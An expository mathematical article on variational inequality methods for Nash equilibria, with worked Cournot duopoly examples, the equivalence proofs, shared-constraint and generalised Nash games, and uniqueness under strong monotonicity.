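# Variational inequality methods for Nash equilibria: strong monotonicity, uniqueness and gradient dynamics

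## What is a variational inequality, and how does it describe an equilibrium?

A variational inequality (VI) is a problem defined by a set of allowed points and a function F that assigns a vector to each of them. A solution is an allowed point from which no move to another allowed point makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the vector there. Minimisation problems take this form, and so do many problems about equilibrium in economics, engineering and transport. In game theory, VIs describe Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. They suit games where players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce or how much power to transmit. F then consists of each player's gradient, the slope of that player's cost with respect to their own choice. The properties of F often show whether a game has exactly one equilibrium, and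 whether players will reach it if each moves down their own gradient.

### Two firms, and a cap on one of them

Two firms sell the same good. Firm 1 produces q1 units and firm 2 produces q2, the market price is 14 minus total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, works through this market, an instance of the model of competition in quantities that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firm 1 earns q1(14 − q1 − q2) − 2q1. Sakos has the firms maximise profit. It is more convenient here to have them minimise a cost, which is profit with the sign reversed:

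- firm 1's cost: q1² + q1q2 − 12q1
- firm 2's cost: q2² + q1q2 − 12q2

Firm 1 controls q1 and nothing else, so the slope that matters to it is the derivative of its own cost with respect to q1, which is 2q1 + q2 − 12. Stacking the two firms' slopes gives

F(q1, q2) = (2q1 + q2 − 12, q1 + 2q2 − 12).

Each firm's cost is an upward-opening parabola in its own quantity, so when both entries are zero, neither firm can lower its cost by changing its output. Setting both entries to zero gives a single solution, (4, 4), where the price is 6 and each firm earns 16.

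Suppose firm 1's factory can make at most 3 units. Firm 2's best reply to an output of 3 is (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. Firm 1's best reply to 4.5 would be 3.75 without the cap, so it makes 3. The equilibrium moves to (3, 4.5), with a price of 6.5 and profits of 13.5 and 20.25. At this point F = (−1.5, 0), which means that firm 1's cost would keep falling, at a rate of 1.5 per unit, if it could raise its output. Solving F = 0 still gives (4, 4), which is no longer feasible because firm 1 cannot make 4 units.

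A floor has the same effect with the opposite sign. If the cap is removed and firm 2's unit cost rises to 9, its slope becomes q1 + 2q2 − 5, and solving F = 0 gives firm 2 a negative output, −2/3. The equilibrium is instead (6, 0), where firm 1 sells alone at a price of 8, below firm 2's unit cost. Firm 2's slope there is +1, so any output would raise its cost. When the only constraint is that quantities cannot be negative, each firm at equilibrium has either zero output or zero slope, and neither number is below zero. Such a system is called a complementarity problem. It is a special case of the VI, and the two subjects share most of their literature.

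### The definition

One inequality covers the unrestricted market, the capped one and the one with an idle firm. To state it in general, take N players, where player i picks an action x_i from a set X_i of numbers or vectors. The cost f_i(x) may depend on the whole profile of actions x = (x_1, …, x_N), and X is the set of all profiles the players can form. Game theorists call this a continuous game. Two assumptions apply throughout:

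- Each X_i is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and the straight line between any two of its points.
- Each f_i is differentiable, and convex in player i's own action: with the other players' actions held fixed, it never curves downward. The theory so far assumes nothing about how f_i curves in the other players' actions.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile x* at which no player i can find an action in X_i that lowers f_i while everyone else keeps to x*. The pseudo-gradient is the vector

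F(x) = (∇₁f₁(x), …, ∇_N f_N(x)),

in which ∇ᵢ stands for the gradient with respect to player i's action alone. The variational inequality is then the problem of finding x* in X such that

⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Under the two assumptions, the solutions of this problem are exactly the Nash equilibria. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) calls this equivalence classical.

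In the capped market, F = (−1.5, 0) at (3, 4.5). The inner product is therefore −1.5(q1 − 3), which is never negative because q1 cannot exceed 3, so the point solves the variational inequality. At (3, 4), F = (−2, −1), and a move to (3, 5) gives an inner product of −1, so this point is not a solution. The inner product is negative because firm 2 would do better by producing more.

The sets X_i in this definition are fixed in advance. In generalised Nash games, one player's choice limits another's options, as when two companies share a pipeline of limited capacity. These games lead to a harder problem, the quasi-variational inequality, in which the set of allowed points depends on the solution.

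### Angles and projections

The inner product of two vectors is positive when the angle between them is acute and negative when it is obtuse. Each player's gradient points in the direction in which that player's cost rises fastest, so moving along −F means that all players move at once, each in the direction that lowers their own cost fastest. At a solution of the VI, no feasible direction makes an acute angle with −F. If x* lies in the interior of X, every direction is feasible, so F(x*) must be zero. On the boundary, −F may point outward. In the capped market it is (1.5, 0), at a right angle to the wall q1 = 3. A move from (3, 4.5) to (2, 6) has direction (−1, 1.5), and its inner product with −F is −1.5, so the angle is obtuse.

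The normal cone at a point is the set of vectors that make no acute angle with any feasible direction there, so a solution is a point where −F lies in the normal cone. Sakos defines the cone with the opposite sign, so in those notes F lies in it.

A further way to write the problem uses projection. For a closed convex set X and any point z, there is exactly one point of X nearest to z, its projection P(z). Nagurney (2017), in *Variational Inequality Theory*, states the result: for any h > 0, x* solves the VI if and only if

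x* = P(x* − hF(x*)).

Suppose each player takes a step of size h down their own gradient and, if this takes them outside their feasible set, projects back to the nearest point in it. The solutions of the variational inequality are the strategy profiles that this procedure leaves unchanged. Each player can project separately because X is the product of the players' feasible sets.

Repeating the step is called gradient play. In the capped market with h = 1/2, suppose both firms start at zero output. Both slopes at (0, 0) are −12, so the step leads to (6, 6), and the cap brings firm 1 back to 3. At (3, 6) the slopes are 0 and 3, so the next step leads to (3, 4.5), where the process stops. It converges this quickly because each firm's cost has second derivative 2 in its own output, so a step of size 1/2 takes each firm directly to its best reply. The value of h does not affect which profiles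 stay fixed, but it strongly affects whether repeated steps converge.

The projection form also lets us apply fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that certain maps send some point to itself. By such a theorem, the VI has at least one solution if X is closed, convex and bounded and F is continuous.

### Why a game is more than a minimisation problem

Minimising a single convex function f over X is also a VI, with F = ∇f. This problem differs from a game in the derivatives of F, which form a matrix J called the game Jacobian. (Some papers use that name for F itself.) If F is the gradient of one smooth function f, then J is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter.

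In a game, each row of J comes from a different player's cost. The entry in row 1, column 2 is the rate at which player 1's slope changes when player 2 moves, and the entry in row 2, column 1 is the rate at which player 2's slope changes when player 1 moves. These two entries need not be equal.

For the two firms, J has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It is symmetric because a unit from either firm lowers the common price by the same amount. F is therefore the gradient of a single function, q1² + q2² + q1q2 − 12q1 − 12q2, and the unrestricted equilibrium (4, 4) is its minimum. Nagurney gives the general rule: if J is symmetric and positive semidefinite (vᵀJv is at least zero for every vector v), solving the VI is the same as minimising a convex function. That function need not be the players' total cost. Here the total cost contains the product q1q2 twice, and minimising it would give a combined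 output of 6 units, two fewer than at equilibrium.

If instead firm 2's output lowers firm 1's price but firm 1's output doesn't affect firm 2's price, the rows of J become (2, 1) and (0, 2), and F is not the gradient of any function. The VI still describes the equilibrium.

An asymmetric J can be split into an antisymmetric part and a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, the matrix flipped across its diagonal. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to vᵀJv, so vᵀJv = vᵀSv for any displacement v. This number measures how much F changes in the direction of v.

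A game is monotone if ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ is nonnegative for all profiles x and y. When F is linear, as in the two-firm market, this inner product equals vᵀSv with v = x − y, so the game is monotone if S has no negative eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is a positive number μ, the inner product is at least μ times the squared distance between x and y, and the game is strongly monotone with constant μ. J. Ben Rosen proved in 1965 that a game satisfying a closely related condition has exactly one equilibrium.

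### A test game

A small family of games shows how J and S can differ. Two players choose numbers x and y, and their costs are

- player 1: x²/2 + bxy
- player 2: y²/2 + cxy

The constant b measures how strongly player 2's action shifts player 1's slope, and c measures how strongly player 1's action shifts player 2's slope. The pseudo-gradient is F = (x + by, cx + y), and its Jacobian J has rows (1, b) and (c, 1). The eigenvalues λ of J satisfy (1 − λ)² = bc, so they are 1 ± √(bc). The symmetric part of J has ones on the diagonal and (b + c)/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 ± (b + c)/2. If the players may choose any real number, (0, 0) is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one unless bc = 1.

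The two-firm market becomes the test game with b = c = 1/2 when we measure outputs from the equilibrium, as x = q1 − 4 and y = q2 − 4, and halve both costs. Halving the costs changes neither firm's best reply. Firm 1's cost is then x²/2 + xy/2 plus terms that firm 1 cannot influence.

| b | c | Eigenvalues of J | Eigenvalues of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 + i and 1 − i | 1 and 1 |
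| 4 | 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

When b = c, J and S are equal. When b = 1 and c = −1, the players have exactly opposed interests in the product xy. The eigenvalues of J are then complex, which means that F has a component that rotates around the equilibrium. S does not include this component.

With b = 4 and c = 0, player 2 chooses 0 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 also chooses 0. This equilibrium is easy to find, but S has a negative eigenvalue, so the game is not monotone. Monotonicity is therefore not necessary for good behaviour, though it is sufficient.

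The last row is a borderline case. With b = c = −1, each player wants to match the other, and every point with x = y is an equilibrium. Facchinei and Kanzow give a slight variation with no equilibrium, in which player 2's cost is y²/2 − (x + 1)y. Player 1 then wants x = y, while player 2 wants y = x + 1. Each cost is strongly convex in the player's own action, but this does not guarantee an equilibrium when the players may choose any number. If both are restricted to the interval from 0 to 10, then (10, 10) is an equilibrium. Player 2's slope there is −1, so it would lower its cost by raising y, but the upper limit prevents this, just as the cap did for firm 1.

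### Where the method came from, and where to read about it

The theory of variational inequalities began in mechanics and the study of partial differential equations. Haim Brezis, in a review quoted in MacTutor's *Guido Stampacchia*, says it began in Italy in the early 1960s and names two founders. One of them, Gaetano Fichera, came to it from mechanics, where he solved the problem of an elastic body resting on a rigid, frictionless surface. Each point of the body's underside either presses on the surface or lifts clear of it, much as a firm at equilibrium either has a profit slope of zero or produces nothing.

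Guido Stampacchia came from potential theory, and his 1964 paper is the usual reference for the inequality. MathWorld's *Stampacchia Theorem* describes the result for a continuous, coercive bilinear form a on a closed convex set. Coercive means that a(v, v) is at least a positive constant times the squared length of v. For a linear F, this is the same condition as strong monotonicity. Stampacchia worked with a form that was not symmetric, so the theory could handle the asymmetry of games before anyone applied it to them.

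Sakos credits Alain Bensoussan with the equivalence between Nash equilibria and VI solutions. Bensoussan's *Points de Nash Dans le Cas de Fonctionnelles Quadratiques et Jeux Differentiels* (1974) treats quadratic costs in Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and applies the results to games in continuous time. Pang and Fukushima (2005), in *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*, credit him more narrowly with recognising the link between generalised Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities.

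The finite-dimensional theory owes much to the study of road traffic. In a traffic equilibrium, no driver can shorten a journey by switching routes. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, let the travel cost on one road depend on the flow on others, as happens at intersections and on two-way streets. She proved that an equilibrium exists, designed an algorithm to compute it and estimated how fast the algorithm converges. M. J. Smith had stated the equilibrium conditions in 1979, and Dafermos recognised them as a VI, which Nagurney calls the breakthrough for the finite-dimensional theory. According to *Network Economics*, no equivalent optimisation problem exists when traffic interactions are asymmetric, for example when a bus delays cars more than a car delays buses.

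For further reading, Nagurney's slides state the basic theorems without proofs, and Sakos proves the ones that concern games. Patrick Harker and Jong-Shi Pang's survey, *Finite-dimensional variational inequality and nonlinear complementarity problems* (1990), covers the field's first decade of rapid growth and lists the problems then open. The standard treatise, Facchinei and Pang's *Finite-Dimensional Variational Inequalities and Complementarity Problems* (2003), is the place to look up an exact theorem or the convergence proof of an algorithm. Facchinei and Kanzow concentrate on games with shared constraints. Engineers may prefer *Convex optimization, game theory, and variational inequality theory* (2010) by Scutari, Palomar and colleagues, which is written for readers in signal processing. It develops the subject alongside convex optimisation, and its motivating problems include wireless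 power control.

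## When are the solutions of the variational inequality exactly the Nash equilibria?

The proof that the two sets coincide has two parts, and only the second needs convex costs. Below, we write (y_i, x*₋ᵢ) for the profile in which player i plays y_i and everyone else plays as in x*.

### Every equilibrium solves the VI

Suppose x* is a Nash equilibrium, and pick any player i and any action y_i in X_i. Because X_i is convex, player i can go part of the way towards y_i, to x*_i + t(y_i − x*_i) for any t between 0 and 1. Let φ(t) be player i's cost after this move, with everyone else at x*. No move lowers the cost, so φ(t) ≥ φ(0) for every t, and the slope of φ at t = 0 cannot be negative. By the chain rule, this means that

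⟨∇ᵢf_i(x*), y_i − x*_i⟩ ≥ 0.

Each player has one such inequality, and adding them gives ⟨F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every y in X, which is the VI.

As Sakos points out, this half of the equivalence does not use the convexity of the costs. Every Nash equilibrium therefore solves the VI in any game with differentiable costs and convex feasible sets.

### With convex costs, every VI solution is an equilibrium

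Now suppose x* solves the VI. The inequality holds for every profile in X, so it holds for (y_i, x*₋ᵢ), in which only player i has moved. All the other players' terms are zero, which leaves the same inequality as before:

⟨∇ᵢf_i(x*), y_i − x*_i⟩ ≥ 0.

So player i's cost does not start to fall as player i sets off towards y_i. It might still fall further along, and this is where convexity comes in. A convex function never drops below any of its tangents, so

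f_i(y_i, x*₋ᵢ) ≥ f_i(x*) + ⟨∇ᵢf_i(x*), y_i − x*_i⟩ ≥ f_i(x*).

Player i therefore gains nothing by switching to y_i, and x* is a Nash equilibrium.

In the capped market, firm 1 produces 3 units at equilibrium, where its cost is −13.5 and the slope of its cost is −1.5. The tangent at that point gives a cost of −12 at an output of 2, and the true cost there is even higher, at −11. The slope at this one point is therefore enough to rule out every smaller output.

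### What the VI gives when costs are not convex

Take a single player who minimises −x²/2 on the interval [−1, 1]. Here F(x) = −x, and the VI asks for a point x* with −x*(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in the interval. It has three solutions:

- At x* = 1 the left side is 1 − x, which is never negative.
- At x* = −1 it is x + 1, which is never negative either.
- At x* = 0 it is zero for every x.

The cost is lowest at −1 and 1, where it equals −1/2, and highest at 0, where it equals 0. The point 0 solves the VI only because the slope is zero at an interior maximum as well as at an interior minimum.

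If we lengthen the interval to [−1, 2], the solutions become −1, 0 and 2. The point 2 has the lowest cost, −2, so it is the Nash equilibrium of this one-player game. At −1 the cost is −1/2, and a small move to the right raises it, although a large one lowers it. This makes −1 a local Nash equilibrium, a profile at which no player can lower their own cost by a small change. At 0 any move lowers the cost, so 0 is not a local Nash equilibrium. Pang (2019), in *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions*, calls any solution of a game's variational formulation a quasi-Nash equilibrium, so all three points are quasi-Nash equilibria.

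Pang also shows that a quasi-Nash point is a local Nash equilibrium if each player's cost curves upward along every feasible direction in which its slope is zero. At 0 the cost is flat in both directions and curves downward, so the condition fails. At −1 the only feasible direction is to the right, where the cost rises at a rate of 1, so there is no flat direction and the condition holds.

With two players, the VI can have a solution when the game has no equilibrium at all. Let both choose a number between −1 and 1, with costs

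- player 1: −x²/2 + 2xy
- player 2: −y²/2 − 2xy

Each cost is concave in the player's own action, so each player prefers an endpoint. Player 1 wants the sign opposite to player 2's, and player 2 wants the same sign as player 1's, so no profile is a Nash equilibrium. Yet F = (−x + 2y, −y − 2x) is zero at (0, 0), which is the only solution of the VI, even though both players would gain by leaving it. The costs of trained neural networks are not convex either, so a VI solution there may be only a quasi-Nash point.

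### Why an equilibrium exists

Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that an equilibrium exists if every feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, and every cost is continuous and convex in the player's own action. No derivatives are needed. The proof, which Sakos gives in full, looks at best replies. Send each profile x to the set of profiles in which every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions in x. This set has three properties:

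- It is never empty, because a continuous cost on a closed, bounded set has a minimum.
- It is convex. If two actions both have the lowest cost, convexity of the cost means that no action between them costs more.
- It has no sudden gaps: if a sequence of profiles converges, and best replies to them converge too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the profiles.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps of this kind, so there is a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies. Each player's strategy in that profile is a best reply to the others' strategies, which makes the profile a Nash equilibrium.

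The game without an equilibrium does not satisfy the convexity condition. When player 2 plays y = 0, player 1's best replies are −1 and 1 but nothing between them. As y passes through zero, player 1's best reply jumps from one end of the interval to the other.

If F exists and is continuous, the projection form from the first section gives a shorter proof that an equilibrium exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a solution of the VI, and by convexity this solution is an equilibrium.

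Strategy sets are often easy to bound. The two firms from the first section can produce any quantity, but neither firm's best reply exceeds 6 units, so limiting both to 6 units leaves the equilibria unchanged.

The existence theorem in Facchinei and Kanzow requires each cost to be only quasi-convex, which is weaker than convex. It means that, for any given amount, the actions whose cost is at most that amount form a convex set. But quasi-convexity doesn't guarantee that every solution of the VI is a Nash equilibrium. The function x³ on [−1, 1] is quasi-convex and has its minimum at −1, but its slope is zero at 0, so 0 also solves the VI.

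### When players share a constraint

The equivalence does not carry over in full to generalised Nash games, in which players limit each other's options. Suppose two players each want one unit of a resource, and only one unit exists. They choose x and y, both at least zero, with x + y at most 1. Their costs are

- player 1: (x − 1)²/2
- player 2: (y − 1)²/2

If player 2 chooses y, player 1 can choose any x from 0 to 1 − y. Player 1's cost decreases as x increases over this whole range, so the best reply is 1 − y. Similarly, player 2's best reply is 1 − x. Every point (x, 1 − x) with x between 0 and 1 is therefore an equilibrium, including (1, 0), where player 2 can only choose 0. An equilibrium in which each player considers only the actions that the others have left open is called a generalised Nash equilibrium.

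The allowed profiles form a triangle, X, and the pseudo-gradient is F = (x − 1, y − 1). At the equilibrium (0.8, 0.2), F = (−0.2, −0.8). Transferring 0.1 from player 1 to player 2 moves the profile by (−0.1, 0.1), and the inner product of this move with F is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. So (0.8, 0.2) does not solve the VI over X. The players do not make this transfer because player 2 cannot increase y until player 1 decreases x, and decreasing x would raise player 1's cost. A similar transfer rules out every other unequal split, and the only solution of the VI is (1/2, 1/2).

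When the players share one convex set X, only half of the equivalence proof holds. If the costs are convex, every solution x* of the VI over X is still a generalised Nash equilibrium, because this half compares x* only with profiles in which a single player has moved. The other half fails because each player's inequality at an equilibrium covers only the moves that player could make alone. Adding the inequalities does not cover a transfer, in which one player's move depends on the other's. Many equilibria may not solve the VI, and Facchinei and Kanzow call the ones that do variational equilibria.

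Shared constraints also complicate the proof of existence. The best replies to (0, 0) are both 1, which together exceed the supply. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium still exists. The proof replaces the separate best replies with one joint problem, which is to minimise the sum of the costs f_i(y_i, x₋ᵢ) over profiles y in X, given x. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile x that solves the joint problem it defines, and this profile is a variational equilibrium.

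### A common price for the constraint

A player's shadow price for a limit is the rate at which that player's cost would fall if the limit were raised slightly. In the example it is 1 − x for player 1 and 1 − y for player 2, so the shadow prices are 0.2 and 0.8 at (0.8, 0.2), and both are 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2). More generally, according to *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012), the variational equilibrium is the generalised equilibrium at which all players have the same shadow prices, or Lagrange multipliers, for the shared constraints.

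At (0.8, 0.2) the edge x + y = 1 is the only active constraint, so the normal cone of the triangle contains only vectors with two equal, non-negative entries. The VI requires −F to be one of these, and −F = (0.2, 0.8) is not. In the players' separate problems, the constraint applies to each player individually, so any two non-negative entries will do. *Monotone operator methods for Nash equilibria in non-potential games*, by Briceño-Arias and Combettes, considers games in which all players share a convex cost that need not be smooth, and proves that every solution of the joint problem is an equilibrium. A shared constraint is the special case in which this cost is zero inside X and infinite outside it, so the example shows that the converse can fail.

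A common price also turns the game into an ordinary one. Suppose a third player, the market, sets a price π ≥ 0 for the resource and maximises π(x + y − 1). Player 1 now minimises (x − 1)²/2 + πx, player 2 minimises (y − 1)²/2 + πy, and each may choose any non-negative amount. All three feasible sets are fixed, so the equivalence applies in full. The pseudo-gradient is (x − 1 + π, y − 1 + π, 1 − x − y), which is zero only at x = y = π = 1/2. Together with this price, the variational equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the three-player game. Pang uses the same construction for general shared constraints.

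Players can also settle on a price without a central market. Parise, Gentile and Lygeros (2017), in *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints*, study games in which each player's cost depends on their own action and the average action. Each player keeps an estimate of the price, raises it when demand exceeds capacity, and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of neighbours in a communication network. If the pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone and the step size is small enough, the players converge to a profile from which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating alone. That amount shrinks to zero as they communicate more often in each round.

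### The choice depends on the units

Doubling a player's cost does not change that player's best replies, so the set of generalised equilibria stays the same. But it can move the variational equilibrium. If we double player 1's cost in the example, F becomes (2(x − 1), y − 1), and the only solution of the VI is (2/3, 1/3).

Rosen's definition allows for this by multiplying each player's cost by a positive weight r_i. A variational equilibrium of the rescaled game is a normalised equilibrium of the original one. In the example, weights r₁ and r₂ give x = r₁/(r₁ + r₂), and the product of weight and shadow price is the same for both players.

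| Split (x, y) | Player 1's shadow price | Player 2's shadow price | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | equal |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 to 1 |
| (4/5, 1/5) | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4 to 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | none |

So for each split in which both players get something, some choice of weights selects it. The splits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also equilibria, but no positive weights select them.

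A larger weight favours the player who has it. Changing the weights from equal to 2:1 lowers player 1's cost from 1/8 to 1/18 and raises player 2's from 1/8 to 2/9. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, describe the weights as a "multiplier bias" that selects one equilibrium among many. The weights have no effect when the feasible sets are fixed separately, because X is then a product and rescaling leaves the VI's solutions unchanged. The next section explains Rosen's condition on the weights, which guarantees that each choice gives a single equilibrium.

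Calling the equal-weight solution fair or natural therefore assumes that the players' costs are measured in comparable units. If one firm counts in euros and another in cents, the VI gives the second firm a hundred times the weight. Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, caution that a variational equilibrium does not always have a clear advantage over the others, though it is simpler to compute. Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, studied games in which players divide a limited resource and found that both kinds of equilibrium can have zero efficiency. In a subclass of these games, he showed that every variational equilibrium is efficient, while the worst generalised equilibrium still has zero efficiency.

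### Quasi-variational inequalities

To describe all the equilibria of the resource game, the set of comparison points has to change with the profile. For a profile x, let K(x) be the set of profiles in which each player's action is allowed given the other players' actions in x. The quasi-variational inequality is the problem of finding x* in K(x*) such that

⟨F(x*), z − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in K(x*).

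At (0.8, 0.2), player 1 can choose anything from 0 to 0.8 and player 2 anything from 0 to 0.2, so K is a rectangle with (0.8, 0.2) at its upper right corner. Both entries of F are negative at that corner, and no point of the rectangle has a larger x or y, so the inequality holds. The transfer to (0.7, 0.3), which ruled this point out before, is no longer allowed because (0.7, 0.3) lies outside the rectangle. When each cost is convex in the player's own action and the sets of allowed actions are closed and convex, the solutions of the quasi-variational inequality are exactly the generalised Nash equilibria.

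Theory and algorithms for this problem are much less developed than those for VIs, so researchers usually settle for the variational equilibria. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) says it does so because generalised equilibria are hard to characterise and compute.

That option is not available when the players do not share the same constraint. Facchinei and Kanzow describe telephone wires that run through one cable and interfere with each other's signals. In their model, each wire is a player that minimises its transmission power while keeping its data rate above a minimum. The power it needs depends on the power in the other wires, and each wire has its own minimum rate, so there is no common set X over which to pose a VI.

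For such games, the standard existence theorem requires each player's set of allowed actions to vary continuously with the others' choices. Bongarti and Hintermüller show that existence still holds without part of this requirement if the pairs (x, z) with z in K(x) form a convex set and at least one profile satisfies everyone's constraints. When the constraints come from differential equations, as in models of gas pipelines, these conditions are easier to check than the part they replace.

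Some economists have doubted that these problems are games at all. Facchinei and Kanzow quote Tatsuro Ichiishi, who objected in 1983 that players would have to know each other's choices before they knew their own options. In the resource game, if two players both choose 0.8 at the same time, they exceed the limit, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't specify what happens next. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the model can serve as a design rule. In the telephone cable, for example, one engineer computes the equilibrium and sets all the power levels. A common price also removes the difficulty, because each player can then choose freely and the limit holds at equilibrium.

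## Why does strong monotonicity give exactly one equilibrium?

A game can have several equilibria even when each player has a fixed feasible set and a cost that is convex in their own action. *Teoria dei giochi*, a set of lecture slides from Pisa, gives an example in which two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Their costs are

- player 1: x² − 2xy
- player 2: y² − 3xy

Player 1's best reply is to copy y, and player 2's is 3x/2, capped at 1, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria. Convexity limits how a player's slope changes when that player moves alone, but both players move between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Player 2's slope, 2y − 3x, falls from 0 to −1 even though y increases. Monotonicity also limits how the slopes change in joint moves like this one.

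### Three grades of monotonicity

F is monotone if ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ is never negative. It is strictly monotone if this inner product is positive whenever x and y differ, and strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if it is at least μ|x − y|² for all x and y in X, where |v| is the length of a vector v.

When a single player chooses one number, F is the slope of that player's cost. F is monotone if this slope never decreases, strictly monotone if it always increases, and strongly monotone if it increases at a rate of at least μ. The function x³ is strictly monotone on the whole line but not strongly monotone, because it is too flat near zero.

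With several players, the inner product has one term per player: the change in that player's slope times the change in their own action. A term is positive when the player's slope and action change in the same direction. In a monotone game, some terms can be negative, but the sum of all the terms cannot. In the Pisa example, the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives 0 for player 1 and −1 for player 2. The sum is −1, so the game is not monotone.

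If only one player changes their action, the sum in the monotonicity condition has a single term, and the condition reduces to convexity of that player's cost in their own action. Every monotone game therefore has costs that are convex in this way, but a game with such costs need not be monotone, as *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) notes.

When the two players in rock-paper-scissors choose probabilities for the three moves, the inner product is zero for every pair of profiles, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. Sakos shows that adding μ/2 times the squared length of each player's probability vector to that player's cost makes the game strongly monotone with constant μ.

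### At most one equilibrium

Suppose x* and y* both solve the VI. Each inequality holds for every feasible profile, so we can test the one at x* against y* and the one at y* against x*:

⟨F(x*), y* − x*⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0.

Adding them gives

⟨F(x*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ 0.

If F is strictly monotone, the left side is positive unless x* = y*, so the VI has at most one solution. Every Nash equilibrium solves the VI, so the game has at most one equilibrium.

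The inner product of F with the direction y* − x* is at least zero at x*, because x* is an equilibrium. Strict monotonicity makes it increase along the straight line from x* to y*, so it is positive at y*. In the opposite direction, x* − y*, the inner product at y* is therefore negative. This means that at least one player could lower their own cost by moving slightly towards their strategy in x* while the others stay at y*, so y* is not an equilibrium.

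The proof uses no derivatives of F and does not require X to be bounded or to be a product of separate feasible sets. *A Projection-Free Algorithm for Variational Inequalities in Hilbert Spaces with Strong Convergence* (2026) applies the same step to operators that assign a set of vectors to a point, as happens when a cost has a kink.

### At least one equilibrium

Strict monotonicity does not guarantee that a solution exists. For example, if a single player minimises e^x over the whole real line, then F(x) = e^x, which is strictly increasing. With no constraints, a solution must satisfy F(x) = 0, but e^x is never zero, so the player can always lower the cost by decreasing x.

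If X is closed and bounded and F is continuous, the existence theorem from the first section gives a solution, and strict monotonicity is enough to make it unique. For example, when restricted to the interval from −R to R, the player chooses −R. As R grows, this solution moves left without bound.

Strong monotonicity prevents this, because F has to change at least in proportion to the distance moved. Choose any feasible profile a. For every feasible x,

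⟨F(x), x − a⟩ ≥ ⟨F(a), x − a⟩ + μ|x − a|² ≥ |x − a| (μ|x − a| − |F(a)|).

The first step uses the definition of strong monotonicity, and the second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If x is further than |F(a)|/μ from a, the right side is positive. The inner product of F(x) with a − x is then negative, so x cannot be a solution.

Take the part of X inside a ball around a with radius slightly larger than |F(a)|/μ. This set is bounded, so the VI has a solution on it, and by the same inequality that solution lies strictly inside the ball. A short step from the solution in any feasible direction stays within the ball, so the VI's inequality holds in every feasible direction and the point solves the VI on all of X.

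A continuous, strongly monotone F thus has exactly one solution on any non-empty closed convex set, bounded or not. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) gives this as the reason for using strong monotonicity instead of Rosen's slightly weaker condition, which he combined with bounded sets. In the two-firm market, where μ = 1, an equilibrium therefore exists even if output has no upper limit.

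Adding a small quadratic term εx²/2 to the cost e^x also restores a solution, because F becomes e^x + εx, which is strongly monotone with constant ε. The solution is about −1.75 for ε = 0.1 and −5.25 for ε = 0.001.

### The Jacobian test

The definitions involve every pair of profiles, but if F is continuously differentiable, we can check one profile at a time. F is then strongly monotone with constant μ exactly when, at every profile in X, all eigenvalues of S, the symmetric part of the game Jacobian J, are at least μ.

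The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix S is the smallest value of vᵀSv over vectors v of length 1. Since vᵀJv = vᵀSv, the test is the same as requiring vᵀJ(z)v ≥ μ|v|² for every profile z and every displacement v.

Suppose the Jacobian J of F satisfies vᵀJv ≥ μ|v|² at every profile and for every vector v. Take two profiles x and y, and let v = x − y. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point y + tv moves in a straight line from y to x, and the inner product ⟨F(y + tv), v⟩ changes at the rate vᵀJv. It therefore rises by at least μ|v|² in total, so ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ|x − y|².

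Conversely, suppose F is strongly monotone, and let z be a point in the interior of X. For a small number t, the profile z + tv is also feasible, so

⟨F(z + tv) − F(z), tv⟩ ≥ μt²|v|².

Dividing by t² and letting t shrink to zero gives vᵀJ(z)v ≥ μ|v|². Because J is continuous, the inequality also holds on the boundary. If X has no interior, as when a player's probabilities must add up to 1, the inequality needs to hold only for displacements within X.

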